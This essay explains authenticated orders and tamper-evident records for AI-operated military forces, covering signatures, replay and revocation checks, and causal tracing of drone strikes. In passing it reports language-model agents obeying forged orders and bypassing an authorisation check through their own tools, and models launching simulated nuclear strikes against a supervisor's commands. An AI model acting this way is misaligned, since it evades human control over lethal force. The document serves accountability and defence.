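# Authenticated orders and tamper-evident command records for AI-operated forces

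## Why orders to machines need a different kind of record

An authenticated order carries proof of who issued it. A tamper-evident command record is a history of orders and the resulting actions in which any later change leaves a trace. Lawyers, engineers and policy researchers have proposed such tools for automated forces, which are armed or supporting military units in which AI systems and uncrewed machines carry out most of the orders. A reviewer (a court, legislature or inspector with the right to examine the record) could then establish who ordered what. Armies already keep logs and written orders, but much of their accountability has also rested on the people who receive the orders, though nobody designed it that way.

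### What human subordinates do

A soldier hears an order, often with others present. The soldier can ask what it means, delay or refuse, and can later tell an investigator what the officer said.

The My Lai prosecutions show how much a court can learn from soldiers who received an order, and the limits of relying on them. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 of them, and a military appeals court upheld the conviction in 1973. The appeals court's opinion appears in *United States, United States v. William L. Calley, Jr*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Calley's own men supplied much of the evidence. Private Paul Meadlo, who had fired into groups of villagers alongside Calley, described the orders and the shooting. Private James Dursi had refused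 a direct order to shoot, and Specialist Robert Maples had refused to hand over his machine gun, but neither refusal stopped the killing.

It proved much harder to establish what Calley had been ordered to do. His captain, Ernest Medina, had briefed the company aloud the day before. Medina testified that he had told the men not to kill women and children. Calley testified that Medina had told them to kill every living thing, and had later ordered him by radio to "waste them". Other witnesses supported both versions of the briefing. The appeals court left the conflict to the court-martial that had heard the witnesses. In *Calley v. Callaway* (1974), which a higher court reversed, a federal judge thought it beyond doubt that most of those testifying believed Medina had ordered everyone killed. A recording of the briefing and the radio traffic would have established what Medina ordered.

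Witnesses also have to come forward. According to JURIST's *The My Lai Massacre Trial Archives*, the cover-up began as soon as the massacre ended, and the facts emerged only because Hugh Thompson and Ronald Ridenhour persisted. Meadlo had left the Army by the time of the investigation, and Time's *My Lai* reports that he testified only after he was assured that his words would not be used against him.

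The law nevertheless depends on the subordinate's judgement. The judge at Calley's trial instructed the court members that a soldier must respond "not as a machine, but as a person". Under those instructions, a subordinate who carries out an unlawful order is excused unless he knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. A soldier therefore has a personal reason to refuse an obviously criminal order.

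It is uncertain how many troops would balk at an unlawful order. In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty US troops, and UMass Amherst (2025) reported that 80% of them understood their duty to uphold the law even against orders. *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (Air Force Times, 2025), the researchers' fuller account, reports that only 9% said they would obey any order, but just a third to a half said they would disobey a specific order to torture prisoners, open fire on civilians, cut off civilians' food, or attack a city with a nuclear bomb. When the question about the bomb came first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of troops whom the researchers had first asked to think about unlawful orders. The questions were hypothetical, and conduct under fire could differ in either direction.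 Some of the troops who would resist imagined doing so indirectly, by asking questions, creating diversions or "becoming violently ill". Such resistance can stop an order without anyone writing down a refusal.

Sometimes a soldier can disobey usefully by not passing a report up the chain of command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel whose computers reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Procedure required him to notify the leadership, but he judged the warning false and reported it as such. He was right, because the satellites had misidentified sunlight on clouds as missiles. Fujimoto and Benz count this as disobedience and ask whether military AI systems can leave room for it.

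### What machines remove and what they add

When AI systems plan an operation and machines carry it out, the commanding officer may need very few people. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that "nobody will be left to refuse or slow-roll" unlawful orders. Several South Korean commanders refused such orders in 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shares the concern. Its January 2026 constitution for its general-access models describes the need for many people's cooperation as a natural check on illegitimate power. Anthropic wants Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

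Machines that refuse orders could replace part of what soldiers do, but relying on them would be rash. A government can use a model whose maker trained it differently, or put pressure on a supplier. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 4 March 2026 after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for operating lethal autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) raises the technical objection that an attacker could exploit a system's capacity to disobey in order to override its safeguards.

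Replacing soldiers with machines removes testimony as well as refusal. A machine cannot remember a briefing, and nobody can punish it. States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, have agreed that humans must retain responsibility because accountability cannot pass to machines. More of the responsibility then falls on whoever gave the order, but the people who could have identified that person are no longer in the chain of command. Supervision during the operation will not always make up for their absence because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, an autonomous military system may act out of radio contact and faster than a commander can intervene.

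Despite these losses, machines have one large advantage because they receive orders as data and can store every message, its time of arrival and what they did next. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) contrasts this with the poor state of ordinary military investigations, which critics fault for missing recordings and for favouring military sources over civilian ones. Britain and the United States have argued that autonomous weapons could make violations easier to investigate, and as early as 2013 researchers proposed a "glass box" that would let investigators see what a weapon did and on what basis.

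It is disputed whether such data would reveal what a human intended. One view that Bo and colleagues report is that harm may be traceable only to complex code, not to anyone's purpose. The opposite view is that users set the target and the conditions of attack in advance, so the system carries out their intent and the link from decision to consequence becomes easier to prove. Much depends on the kind of system. If a person specified a target and the conditions for striking it, the stored instruction is unusually good evidence of purpose. But if the person gave a broad goal and a learned model chose the target, investigators may see the model's inputs and outputs without learning why it chose that target.

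Records of an AI system's reasoning might help there. Forethought considers AI systems in principle much easier to audit than people, because they "think out loud" and leave records that other AI systems can search. But Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that displays flawless authentication logs while its actual reasoning moves towards a strike. A model's account of its own reasons is therefore weaker evidence than a stored record of the message it received and the action it took.

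These records exist only if someone chooses to keep them. Forethought notes that government contracts with AI companies often require zero data retention, meaning the company keeps no copy of what passes through its system. A force that owns its machines can likewise switch recording off, or keep the files and edit them. The technical work is largely about making edits detectable and omissions harder.

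### Orders, records and tampering

An order here is any instruction that changes what automated forces do, from a mission plan to a command to fire. The definition is deliberately wide because a plan under which a drone swarm treats every vehicle on a road as hostile may matter more than the later signal that releases a weapon. The issuer is the identified person in whose name the order is given. An unlawful order is one that breaks domestic law or the law of armed conflict, regardless of who signed it.

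The command record stores orders, approvals and the resulting machine actions, with their times and authors. It should include actions because what a machine does can differ from what it was ordered to do. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations from 2025 in which language models launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands. If the record held only orders, a reviewer could not tell such a malfunction from an action taken on an order that nobody logged.

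A tamper-evident record can be changed after it is written, but a checker can detect the change. This is a more modest goal than a tamper-proof record, which nobody could change. No one can promise a tamper-proof record on a military computer, because the computer's owner can always destroy the disk. The foil seal on a medicine bottle is tamper-evident. It doesn't stop anyone from opening the bottle, but it shows the next person that someone has. Two cryptographic tools make changes to a record detectable in a similar way.

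A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The word "hello" produces a hash that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter alters a single bit in the usual encoding, and the hash then begins 185f8db3. The designers intended that nobody be able to find a second file with the same hash. If an inspector holds yesterday's hash of a log and the log no longer produces it, someone has changed the log. The inspector must keep that hash separately, because anyone who can edit the log can also compute a new hash and store it alongside.

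A digital signature is a code that a person makes with a private key, which is a secret number, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. RSA, one widely used method, works the same way with small numbers as with real ones. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and an order has the hash 4. To sign the order, the issuer raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A checker raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the order's hash. If someone alters the order and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still yields 4, so the check fails. The altered order would need the signature 14, which the issuer would compute with the private key. With numbers this small, anyone could also find 14 by trial, so real RSA keys commonly use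 numbers of more than 600 digits.

A successful signature check shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not whether that person was the officer the key is registered to.

### Four questions to keep apart

A reviewer who opens a command record needs to know who issued the order, whether anyone has altered the record since, whether the record is complete, and whether the order was lawful. Signatures help establish who issued the order, and hashes help detect alterations. A record is complete if it contains every order and action it should, and no calculation on a file can reveal a telephone call that nobody logged. Whether the order was lawful is a legal judgement, and an unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners, can still be validly signed and recorded in a complete, unaltered log.

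The disputed question varies from case to case. Judge Quinn, who wrote the 1973 opinion in the My Lai case, saw no disagreement that an order to kill people in custody was illegal, and the dispute in court was over whether Medina had given one. After a drone strike on a truck, everyone might agree on who ordered it, but its lawfulness would depend on what the issuer knew about the people nearby. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish military objectives from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, and a bare command to fire contains almost no information about any of these. A useful record would therefore have to preserve the information the issuer saw along with the order itself.

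### The setting in 2026

These questions have become pressing in the United States. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described a 30 November memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operation and 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander. The command needs a new statute, though the memo's two signatories added that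 the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. The milestones that Vincent lists cover career fields, acquisition powers and the choice of commander, but not records of orders.

The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The department says it has sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East (*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, 2026). The War Department's AI strategy includes AI-powered swarms and "battle management agents", software that would help run a fight as well as supply information about it. Forethought cites reports that the US military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for targeting in the war with Iran. Humans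 still command these forces, but fewer people stand between a commander's order and its effect.

A soldier's refusal can stop an order before anyone dies, but a log entry cannot stop an issuer who holds a valid key. It can restrain the issuer only if the issuer expects the order to be logged and a reviewer to read it later and act. An issuer who expects to control the reviewers, or who sincerely thinks the order is lawful, may sign it without hesitation. It is therefore unclear whether such records deter unlawful orders or only document them.

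## How an order is tied to the person who issued it

A signature check links an order to a private key. To link the key to an officer, a force needs an authority that vouches for the connection and machines that reject any order they cannot verify.

An AI system that judges from the wording alone whether an order is genuine may obey a false one. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested 15 language models, acting as civilian software agents, against eight attack scenarios drawn from recorded incidents. Among the fully evaluated models, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. No attack succeeded when a program on a separate computer verified the sender of every message and checked each action against that sender's permissions. This check worked only if the agent had no other way to act. In trials with two agent programs that kept their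 own built-in tools, the model used those tools and bypassed the check. A drone with a maintenance port that accepts unsigned commands would have the same weakness.

### From credential to signed order

The process starts with a credential, a signed file in which an authority states that a public key belongs to a particular officer. Suppose Colonel Ruiz commands a group of drones. She goes to her defence ministry's credential office, proves her identity and receives a smart card. The chip on the card generates a private key, which never leaves it, and a matching public key. If the office generated the private key itself, it could keep a copy and sign orders as Ruiz. The office then signs the credential, which links the public key to her name, rank and post, and lists the units she commands, the kinds of order she may give and the dates the credential is valid.

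Ruiz's order follows a fixed format with required fields. Unlike a spoken briefing, such as Captain Medina's before My Lai, the form makes her commit to a unit, an area and a period. The order, serial number 417, directs Drone Company B to watch a road inside a named map square from 06:00 to 09:00 on 12 March, and to report vehicles without firing. Her computer calculates the order's hash, she enters her PIN, and the chip signs the hash.

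*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a similar format for whole mission plans. A planner writes the plan as an ordinary operation order and pairs paragraphs with machine-readable rules, each stating a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. The machine checks its actions against the rules, so an officer who reads only the prose may approve rules she has not understood.

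A smart card protects the signing key better than it protects the signer from being deceived. The card has no screen, and its chip signs whatever hash the computer sends. Malicious software could show Ruiz an order to observe while sending the chip the hash of an order to fire. A separate device that displays the order's fields before it signs would remove most of this risk.

### Checking a sample order

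Technicians installed the credential office's public key on the drones before the mission. Order 417 arrives at 06:02 with a copy of Ruiz's credential. Each drone runs the checks below and rejects the order if any fails.

| Check | What the drone compares | Result for order 417 |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | The office's signature and the validity dates | Genuine, valid until 31 March |
| Signature | The order's hash and Ruiz's signature, using her public key | They match |
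| Rank and post | Her rank and post with those required for this kind of order | A colonel in command of the group, where a major would suffice |
| Scope | The unit, area and action with the limits in her credential | Her own company, inside her sector, observation only |
| Freshness | The time limit with the clock, and the serial number with a list of those already used | Within the period, and 417 is new |
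| Revocation | Her credential with the latest list of cancelled ones | Not on the 05:30 list |

Suppose an enemy has recorded the transmission and sends it again at 08:00 to draw the drones back to a road they have left. This is called a replay attack. The signature is still valid because the text has not changed, and the time limit has not passed. The drones reject the order because they have already accepted one numbered 417.

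If jamming had instead delayed the first transmission until 09:10, the drones would have rejected it as expired, even though none of them had seen the number before. Changing 09:00 to 12:00 to evade the time limit would have invalidated the signature.

Kodathala's system applies the same pair of freshness checks to civilian messages. It accepts a message only within a 300-second window and only once, and it gives a specific reason for each rejection. All copies of the checking program share one list of used numbers. Drones that are out of contact with one another cannot share a list, so a replay would succeed against any drone that missed the first transmission. Replaying an order to watch a road does little harm, but if an order to fire one missile is addressed to the whole company, every drone that receives it might fire. An order for a one-time action therefore has to name a single machine.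 The time window also requires a trustworthy clock, and many drones take the time from satellite signals that an enemy can fake.

Revocation is harder, because news of it has to reach the machines. Suppose Ruiz loses her card at 07:00, a thief learns the PIN, and the office cancels her credential at 07:15. A drone that misses the cancellation because it is behind a mountain will keep accepting the thief's orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that this can continue only until the credential expires, which in Ruiz's case could take 19 days. Making her renew the credential every day would reduce the limit to one day, but drones that lost contact for longer than that would then refuse Ruiz's own orders.

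Strict checks can also block genuine orders. In a simulated banking test, Kodathala's system stopped all seven payments and other actions that an attacker tried to cause, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. For armed drones, the most serious mistake of this kind might be rejecting a recall order. A force could let more people order a halt than order an attack, although an enemy who stole any of their keys could then stop the operation.

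### What a valid signature leaves open

Even when order 417 passes every check, the signature proves only that Ruiz's key signed this text. It does not prove that Ruiz was holding the card, that nobody was threatening her, that she understood the order or that she had lawful authority to give it. A PIN or a fingerprint reader makes a stolen card harder to use, but someone can force her to unlock it. The scope check compares the order with limits an office wrote in advance. If those limits permit strikes on vehicles in her sector, an order to hit a vehicle full of refugees will pass. Kodathala describes the same limitation in *aiAuthZ*, which does not stop an authorised user from doing harm that their permissions allow.

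Nuclear forces have worked with this limitation for decades. To order a launch, an American president identifies himself to a military command centre by answering a challenge with a code from a card he carries. The centre sends the order, with authentication codes, to the missile crews. In each underground launch centre, two officers open a locked safe, compare the codes with sealed copies and, if they match, turn their keys together. The crew can tell from the matching codes that the order came through the authorised system, but not how the president reached the decision.

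In late 1973, during the Watergate scandal, Major Harold Hering was training as a missile officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, and in 1975 a board of officers recommended his discharge. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know. It had a serious argument, since a threat to retaliate within minutes is weaker if every crew may first judge whether the president is sane. But the codes used to authenticate a launch order could not show that the president was sane, because a deranged president could also read them out.

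James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, later said that in Nixon's last days in office he had told commanders to check unusual White House orders with him. This precaution depended on people who could hold an order while they telephoned to check it. Machines can pause like this only if their rules require it, for instance by requiring a second signature, as *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests for selected kinds of attack. The Air Force's argument against pausing is weaker for automated forces, because few of their orders need to take effect as fast as a nuclear launch.

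Unlike digital signatures, the nuclear codes rely on matching secrets held by the sender and the crew, so anyone with the crew's copy could produce a valid code. Kodathala's system has the same property because the checking program holds each user's secret authentication key. This is enough to keep outsiders out, but years later a valid code could not show a court whether the commander or the operator of the checking program had produced it. With a digital signature, the drone holds only the public key, which neither its operator nor an enemy who captures the drone can use to sign an order as Ruiz.

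### Borrowed keys, staff signatures and the register

A key identifies one person only as long as nobody else can use it. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Clinton, wrote in his 2010 memoir *Without Hesitation* that the president's code card was missing for months around 2000. The official who was supposed to inspect it regularly had accepted an aide's assurance that the president had it.

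People also lend credentials to get their work done. Hassidim and colleagues (2017) surveyed 299 medical staff, and 220 said they had obtained a colleague's password to the records system. A commander at a military headquarters who wants to sleep may be similarly tempted to leave the card in the reader and tell the duty officer the PIN. Every order issued that night would then carry the commander's signature, and if one were unlawful, the commander and the duty officer could each blame the other.

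Paper orders already offer a more honest method. A US Army staff officer can sign a document in his or her own name beneath the words "for the commander". In the digital equivalent, the duty officer signs with a personal key. A credential signed beforehand by the commander states whose authority the officer exercises and within what limits. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Australia's defence policy takes a similar approach by requiring an identifiable accountable officer for each AI-enabled function and documentation whenever that accountability passes to someone else.

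American presidents have used a looser arrangement. In 2005 the Justice Department advised that a president may sign a bill by directing a subordinate to affix his signature, provided the president has made the decision. In 2025 President Trump ordered an investigation into whether aides had used Joe Biden's signing machine without his knowledge, and Biden said he had made the decisions himself. Only evidence beyond the signatures themselves, such as emails, minutes or witnesses, could show who had decided.

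The register of credentials is a greater weakness than any single card, because whoever controls it decides whom the machines will obey. A corrupt registrar could issue a second credential in Ruiz's name for a key that someone else holds, or cancel the credentials of officers who might object to a planned order. Intruders committed the first kind of abuse on the civilian internet in 2011, when they broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for websites' keys, and issued themselves false credentials for Google and other sites. Someone then used those credentials to spy on internet users in Iran.

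*Law at the Speed of AI* would give the register to an independent body whose controllers owe legal duties comparable to those of officers of the court. But its design keeps the current status of each machine's credential on a separate control system and updates the register only after a revocation, so the independent body could document an improper revocation but not prevent it. An army may also resist giving outsiders a current list of who commands what. A workable compromise might leave daily administration with the military and require an outside body to countersign each new credential.

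### Signatures that have to last for decades

A drone uses the signature on order 417 for only three hours, but a court may need it for half a century or more. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes. In December 2022 a German court convicted Irmgard Furchner, aged 97, for her work as secretary to the commandant of the Stutthof concentration camp between 1943 and 1945.

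Over such periods the mathematics behind a signature may fail. Someone who learned how to compute private keys from public ones could write a new order, backdate it to the year of the crime and sign it as Ruiz. Ruiz could also disown a genuine order by arguing that anyone might have forged it.

In July 2026 this happened to HAWK, a signature scheme that no army had yet adopted. HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could one day break RSA and most other signatures now in use. In May NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) had listed HAWK among the schemes that advanced after 18 months of evaluation by the US standards agency. The scheme hides its private key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of the grid could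 at least halve the number of dimensions in the problem, but no one yet knew whether an attacker could find one.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a weakness in the HAWK signature scheme. The work took the model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher working with it was not a lattice expert. Straznickas and Weis (2026) describe the resulting attack, which recovers the private key. For the smallest version of HAWK, it reduces the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength.

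Outsiders could easily check the result by running the code on a weakened version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovered keys and signed messages of their choice, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains. HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the security firm Qtonic Quantum (2026). Two years of expert review had missed the flaw, so a scheme's good record so far gives limited assurance for an archive that must last fifty years.

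On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. They did not name the methods, so the keeper of a command record cannot tell from the statement whether its signatures depend on one of them. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the NIST standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned.

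The security of the new standards is somewhat uncertain too. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, also relies on lattices. The HAWK attack does not affect it, but in late November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the family of lattices that ML-DSA uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimated that even against the smallest version of ML-DSA, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, many more than older attacks need. The group nevertheless expects improved attacks. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly.

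For a command record, that advice could mean signing each order twice, with ML-DSA and with SLH-DSA, a standard that relies only on hashes, so that a forger would have to break both. An SLH-DSA signature is at least 7,856 bytes, which is a burden on a weak radio link, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes. The officer could send the drones only the ML-DSA signature and store both.

Better signature schemes protect only new orders, but archivists can protect those already signed with renewed time-stamps. A time-stamping service takes a hash of the order and its signature, adds the date and time, and signs the result. A stamp from March 2027 shows that Ruiz's signature existed by then, so someone who steals or computes her key in 2040 cannot pass off a new order as an old one. Before the service's signature method becomes unsafe, a second service uses a newer method to stamp the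 order, Ruiz's signature and credential, the revocation list and the first stamp together. A court in 2060 checks the latest stamp and works backwards, confirming at each step that the earlier stamp existed while its method was still safe. One stamp can cover many orders if the service stamps a log head, the signed hash that commits a log's keeper to every entry so far.

Hash methods can also become less secure over time. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, a once-standard method. When a method weakens, an archivist has to compute new hashes from the original orders, which is possible only if someone has kept them.

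Renewal works only if it happens before the signature method is broken. A timestamp added later shows only that the bundle existed when forgers could already have made it. The archivist may not know when forgery became possible, because a government that learns how to forge signatures has a strong reason to keep that secret. It is safer to renew early and to use methods that are unlikely to be broken at the same time.

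The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the timetable for American forces to adopt post-quantum signatures. Its requirements cover networks critical to military activities (NSA, 2022). New purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Equipment already in service is a harder problem, and in an advisory of 2 December the NSA tells operators to decide what to do about devices they cannot patch. These include drones whose signature check is fixed in a chip. If the old signature method fails, such a drone will accept forged orders until someone replaces the chip or grounds the drone.

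## How a machine's action is traced back to an order

Colonel Ruiz signs order 417 once. If Drone Company B has 40 drones and each sends ten messages a minute about its route and the vehicles it detects, the company produces 72,000 messages during the three-hour watch. Ruiz reads almost none of them. An investigator who later wants to know why one drone turned south at 07:14 needs a link between that turn and her order.

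Investigators trace a machine's action back to an order through the delegation chain, the steps by which one person's order becomes tasks for AI systems and then machine actions. Engineers can document each step with a delegated credential, which sets out what a machine may do and under whose authority, and a citation, which is the hash of the earlier message that the machine acted on. An investigator needs both because a drone may have permission to fire without having received a task to fire, or may receive a task from a sender who had no authority to give it.

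### Authority that narrows at each step

Suppose that in her next order, number 418, Ruiz tells a planning AI at her headquarters to use drones 3 and 8 to find and destroy rocket launchers. The drones may fire two missiles in total, inside one map square, between 10:00 and 12:00. Ruiz's credential covers all her units across her sector. She signs a narrower one for the planning AI, limited to the drones, area, times and missiles in the order. The planning AI then signs a credential for each drone that allows it one missile. Before drone 3 accepts its task, it checks every signature up to Ruiz's and confirms that no credential allows more than the one above it. If a software fault led the planning AI to add the neighbouring square, drone 3 would reject the task.

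Limits on totals are harder to enforce by making each drone's credential narrower than the planning AI's. If the planning AI had an allowance of two missiles and could choose its own drones, it could give four of them one missile each. Each credential would be narrower than its own, but the total would be four. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes limits for a whole group of machines, but drones that are out of contact with one another cannot keep a shared count.

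The same paper sets out the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a signed mission plan is a legal instrument, like a power of attorney. A force first registers each machine, with the defence organisation as the responsible legal person. An instrument attached to the entry names an accountable officer and sets the extent of the authority. An officer's approval gives a mission plan legal effect, and the register records that officer as the person who set its scope. Each delegated credential becomes an entry beneath the machine that issued it. If an enemy shoots down drone 3, the register still shows under whose authority it flew.

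In a fictional exercise in the paper, a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where the radio link is likely to fail. Before launch, the control system loads four rules onto a dedicated chip in the drone. The chip checks each manoeuvre against the rules and blocks any that breaks them, even without a link. The drone's authority ends when it reaches the limits in the plan, which for other missions could include an area, a period and certain classes of target. When the link returns, the drone sends a record of each decision the chip made, and the control system checks the records against two further rules. AULA also lets a machine refer a doubtful action to a named commander, whose answer becomes part of the record.

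Loading the limits before launch is the strongest part of the design, because it works even when nobody can contact the drone. It works best for limits that a chip can easily measure, such as whether the drone is inside a boundary. A rule about classes of target depends on how accurately the software recognises targets. AULA is also still only a design. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists a formal specification, a threat model and empirical tests as open work, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

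### A strike outside the permitted area

At 10:40, drones 3 and 8 each misidentified a grain truck as a rocket launcher and hit it at the same moment. Either missile alone would have destroyed it. The truck was 400 metres outside the square. Both drones had logged its position correctly, but a fault had disabled their boundary checks.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a way to analyse such an event. They designed their system, Audita, for factories and warehouses where AI systems command robots, but the chain of commands has the same form. Each message contains its author, its content, the hashes of the messages it acts on, the effect it should have and a signature. The citations join the messages into a graph, which an investigator can follow backwards from the strike. Applied to the truck, Audita's rules give these results:

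| Author | Message | Message cited | Causal score | Registered duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz (issuer) | Order 418, with the target type and boundary | None | 1 | Kept |
| Planning AI | Task to both drones, with the same target type and boundary | Order 418 | 1 | Kept (relay only) |
| Drone 3 | Command to release a missile at the truck | The planning AI's task | 1/2 | Broken |
| Drone 8 | Command to release a missile at the truck | The planning AI's task | 1/2 | Broken |

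To calculate the scores, the program first discards every command whose effect never reached the outcome. If drone 8's missile had landed in a ditch, its command would have scored zero. The program then looks for a minimal cause, meaning a set of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome and which contains no message it could do without. While it tests a set, it may hold other messages fixed as they actually were. The score is:

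1 ÷ (number of messages in the minimal cause + number of messages held fixed)

Each party receives the highest score that any of its messages earns. The strike would not have happened without Ruiz's order, so the order is a minimal cause by itself and scores 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1. The planning AI's task scores 1 for the same reason. Removing drone 3's command alone would not have saved the truck, because drone 8's missile would still have destroyed it. The program has to remove both commands to prevent the truck's destruction, so the minimal cause contains two messages and each drone scores 1 ÷ (2 + 0), or one half. A method that removed only one command at a time would show no effect from either drone.

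Holding messages fixed matters when one machine backs up another. Suppose drone 8 was to fire only if drone 3 missed, and it reported holding its fire after drone 3's hit. If the program removed only drone 3's command, drone 8 would fire instead and the truck would still burn. So the program holds drone 8's report fixed while removing drone 3's command, and the truck survives. Drone 3 again scores one half, because one message is in the cause and one is held fixed.

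Ruiz scores twice as much as the drones that broke the rule, but the scores are not shares of blame, and in this example they add up to 3. Audita assesses duties separately and finds a party culpable only if it both broke a registered duty and helped to cause the harm. Ruiz kept her duties, so she is not culpable. The planning AI passed on her terms unchanged, so the program flags it as a conduit. If the planning AI had moved the boundary by 500 metres, it would have been in breach and the drones would have been following their task.

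No court can punish a drone, but investigators can use the finding to locate the faulty boundary check and the people who wrote, tested and approved it. Such findings are less useful when the order itself is unlawful. If Ruiz had ordered a strike on a truck that she knew was full of refugees, every machine might have met its registered duties, and the graph would trace the strike to her. Audita could test her order only against duties that a computer can check from the record. A court would have to decide what she knew, and under the law of command responsibility, officers who gave no order can also be liable. Du and Chen therefore offer their results as an input to legal judgement.

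### How well the scoring works

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models that solved school mathematics problems, some with planted faults. They measured error as the total gap between the reported scores and the correct ones. Using a language model to read the log and name a culprit gave an average error of 0.589. The version of Audita without access to the correct answers had an average error of 0.159. The best competing method, which used game theory to divide credit among contributors, had an error of 0.223, but it beat Audita when the teams ran on the weakest of the three models tested.

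The second test used simulated robot accidents modelled on 42 public accident reports. Audita recovered the correct scores for every type of accident, including those that either of two commands would have caused on its own. In 300 accidents without a culprit, Audita identified no culprit, whereas the language-model judges named one every time, even though their instructions offered "none" as an answer.

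Audita's perfect scores show only that the program calculates what its designers intended, because Du and Chen defined the correct answers with the same theory of causation that Audita applies. A judge might assign responsibility differently. On an outside collection of 184 logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent in 41% of cases, compared with 41% to 51% for language-model judges.

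The security tests are more directly relevant to a command record. When Du and Chen added forged entries to an unsigned copy of the log, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials. With signatures, the program excluded the forgeries and its verdict did not change. However, an insider with valid keys who controlled the planning AI could still make it attack a market only if drone 5's routine weather report arrived, and make it cite that report. Drone 5 would then be a real cause of the attack, since the attack would not have happened without its report. Du and Chen staged attacks of this sort in 600 incidents, and the framed party's causal score rose to 1 every time. Audita never found that party culpable, because it had broken no duty.

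These guarantees rest on three assumptions, and war strains all of them:

- Investigators can rerun the event exactly, with the same models, software and surroundings. They could rerun the planning AI, but they would have to simulate the weather and the enemy. If a rerun is not exact, Audita can offer only statistical support for a cause.
- All influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel, which an unlogged telephone call would defeat.
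- Nobody steals a signing key. Lending a card defeats this assumption too.

Large incidents are also slow to trace, because the computing time doubles with each additional message that might be a cause. In one second, Audita could analyze an incident with about eight such messages. With 27, the doubling would bring the time to about six days, so investigators of a strike by a large swarm would have to shorten the list first.

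### Orders that fit almost any action

The boundary in order 418 was precise enough that a drone could clearly violate it. Armies often deliberately give less precise orders. Under mission command, a doctrine that many Western forces endorse, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves the method to subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this doctrine to machines, which could split a mission into parts and delegate them to other machines.

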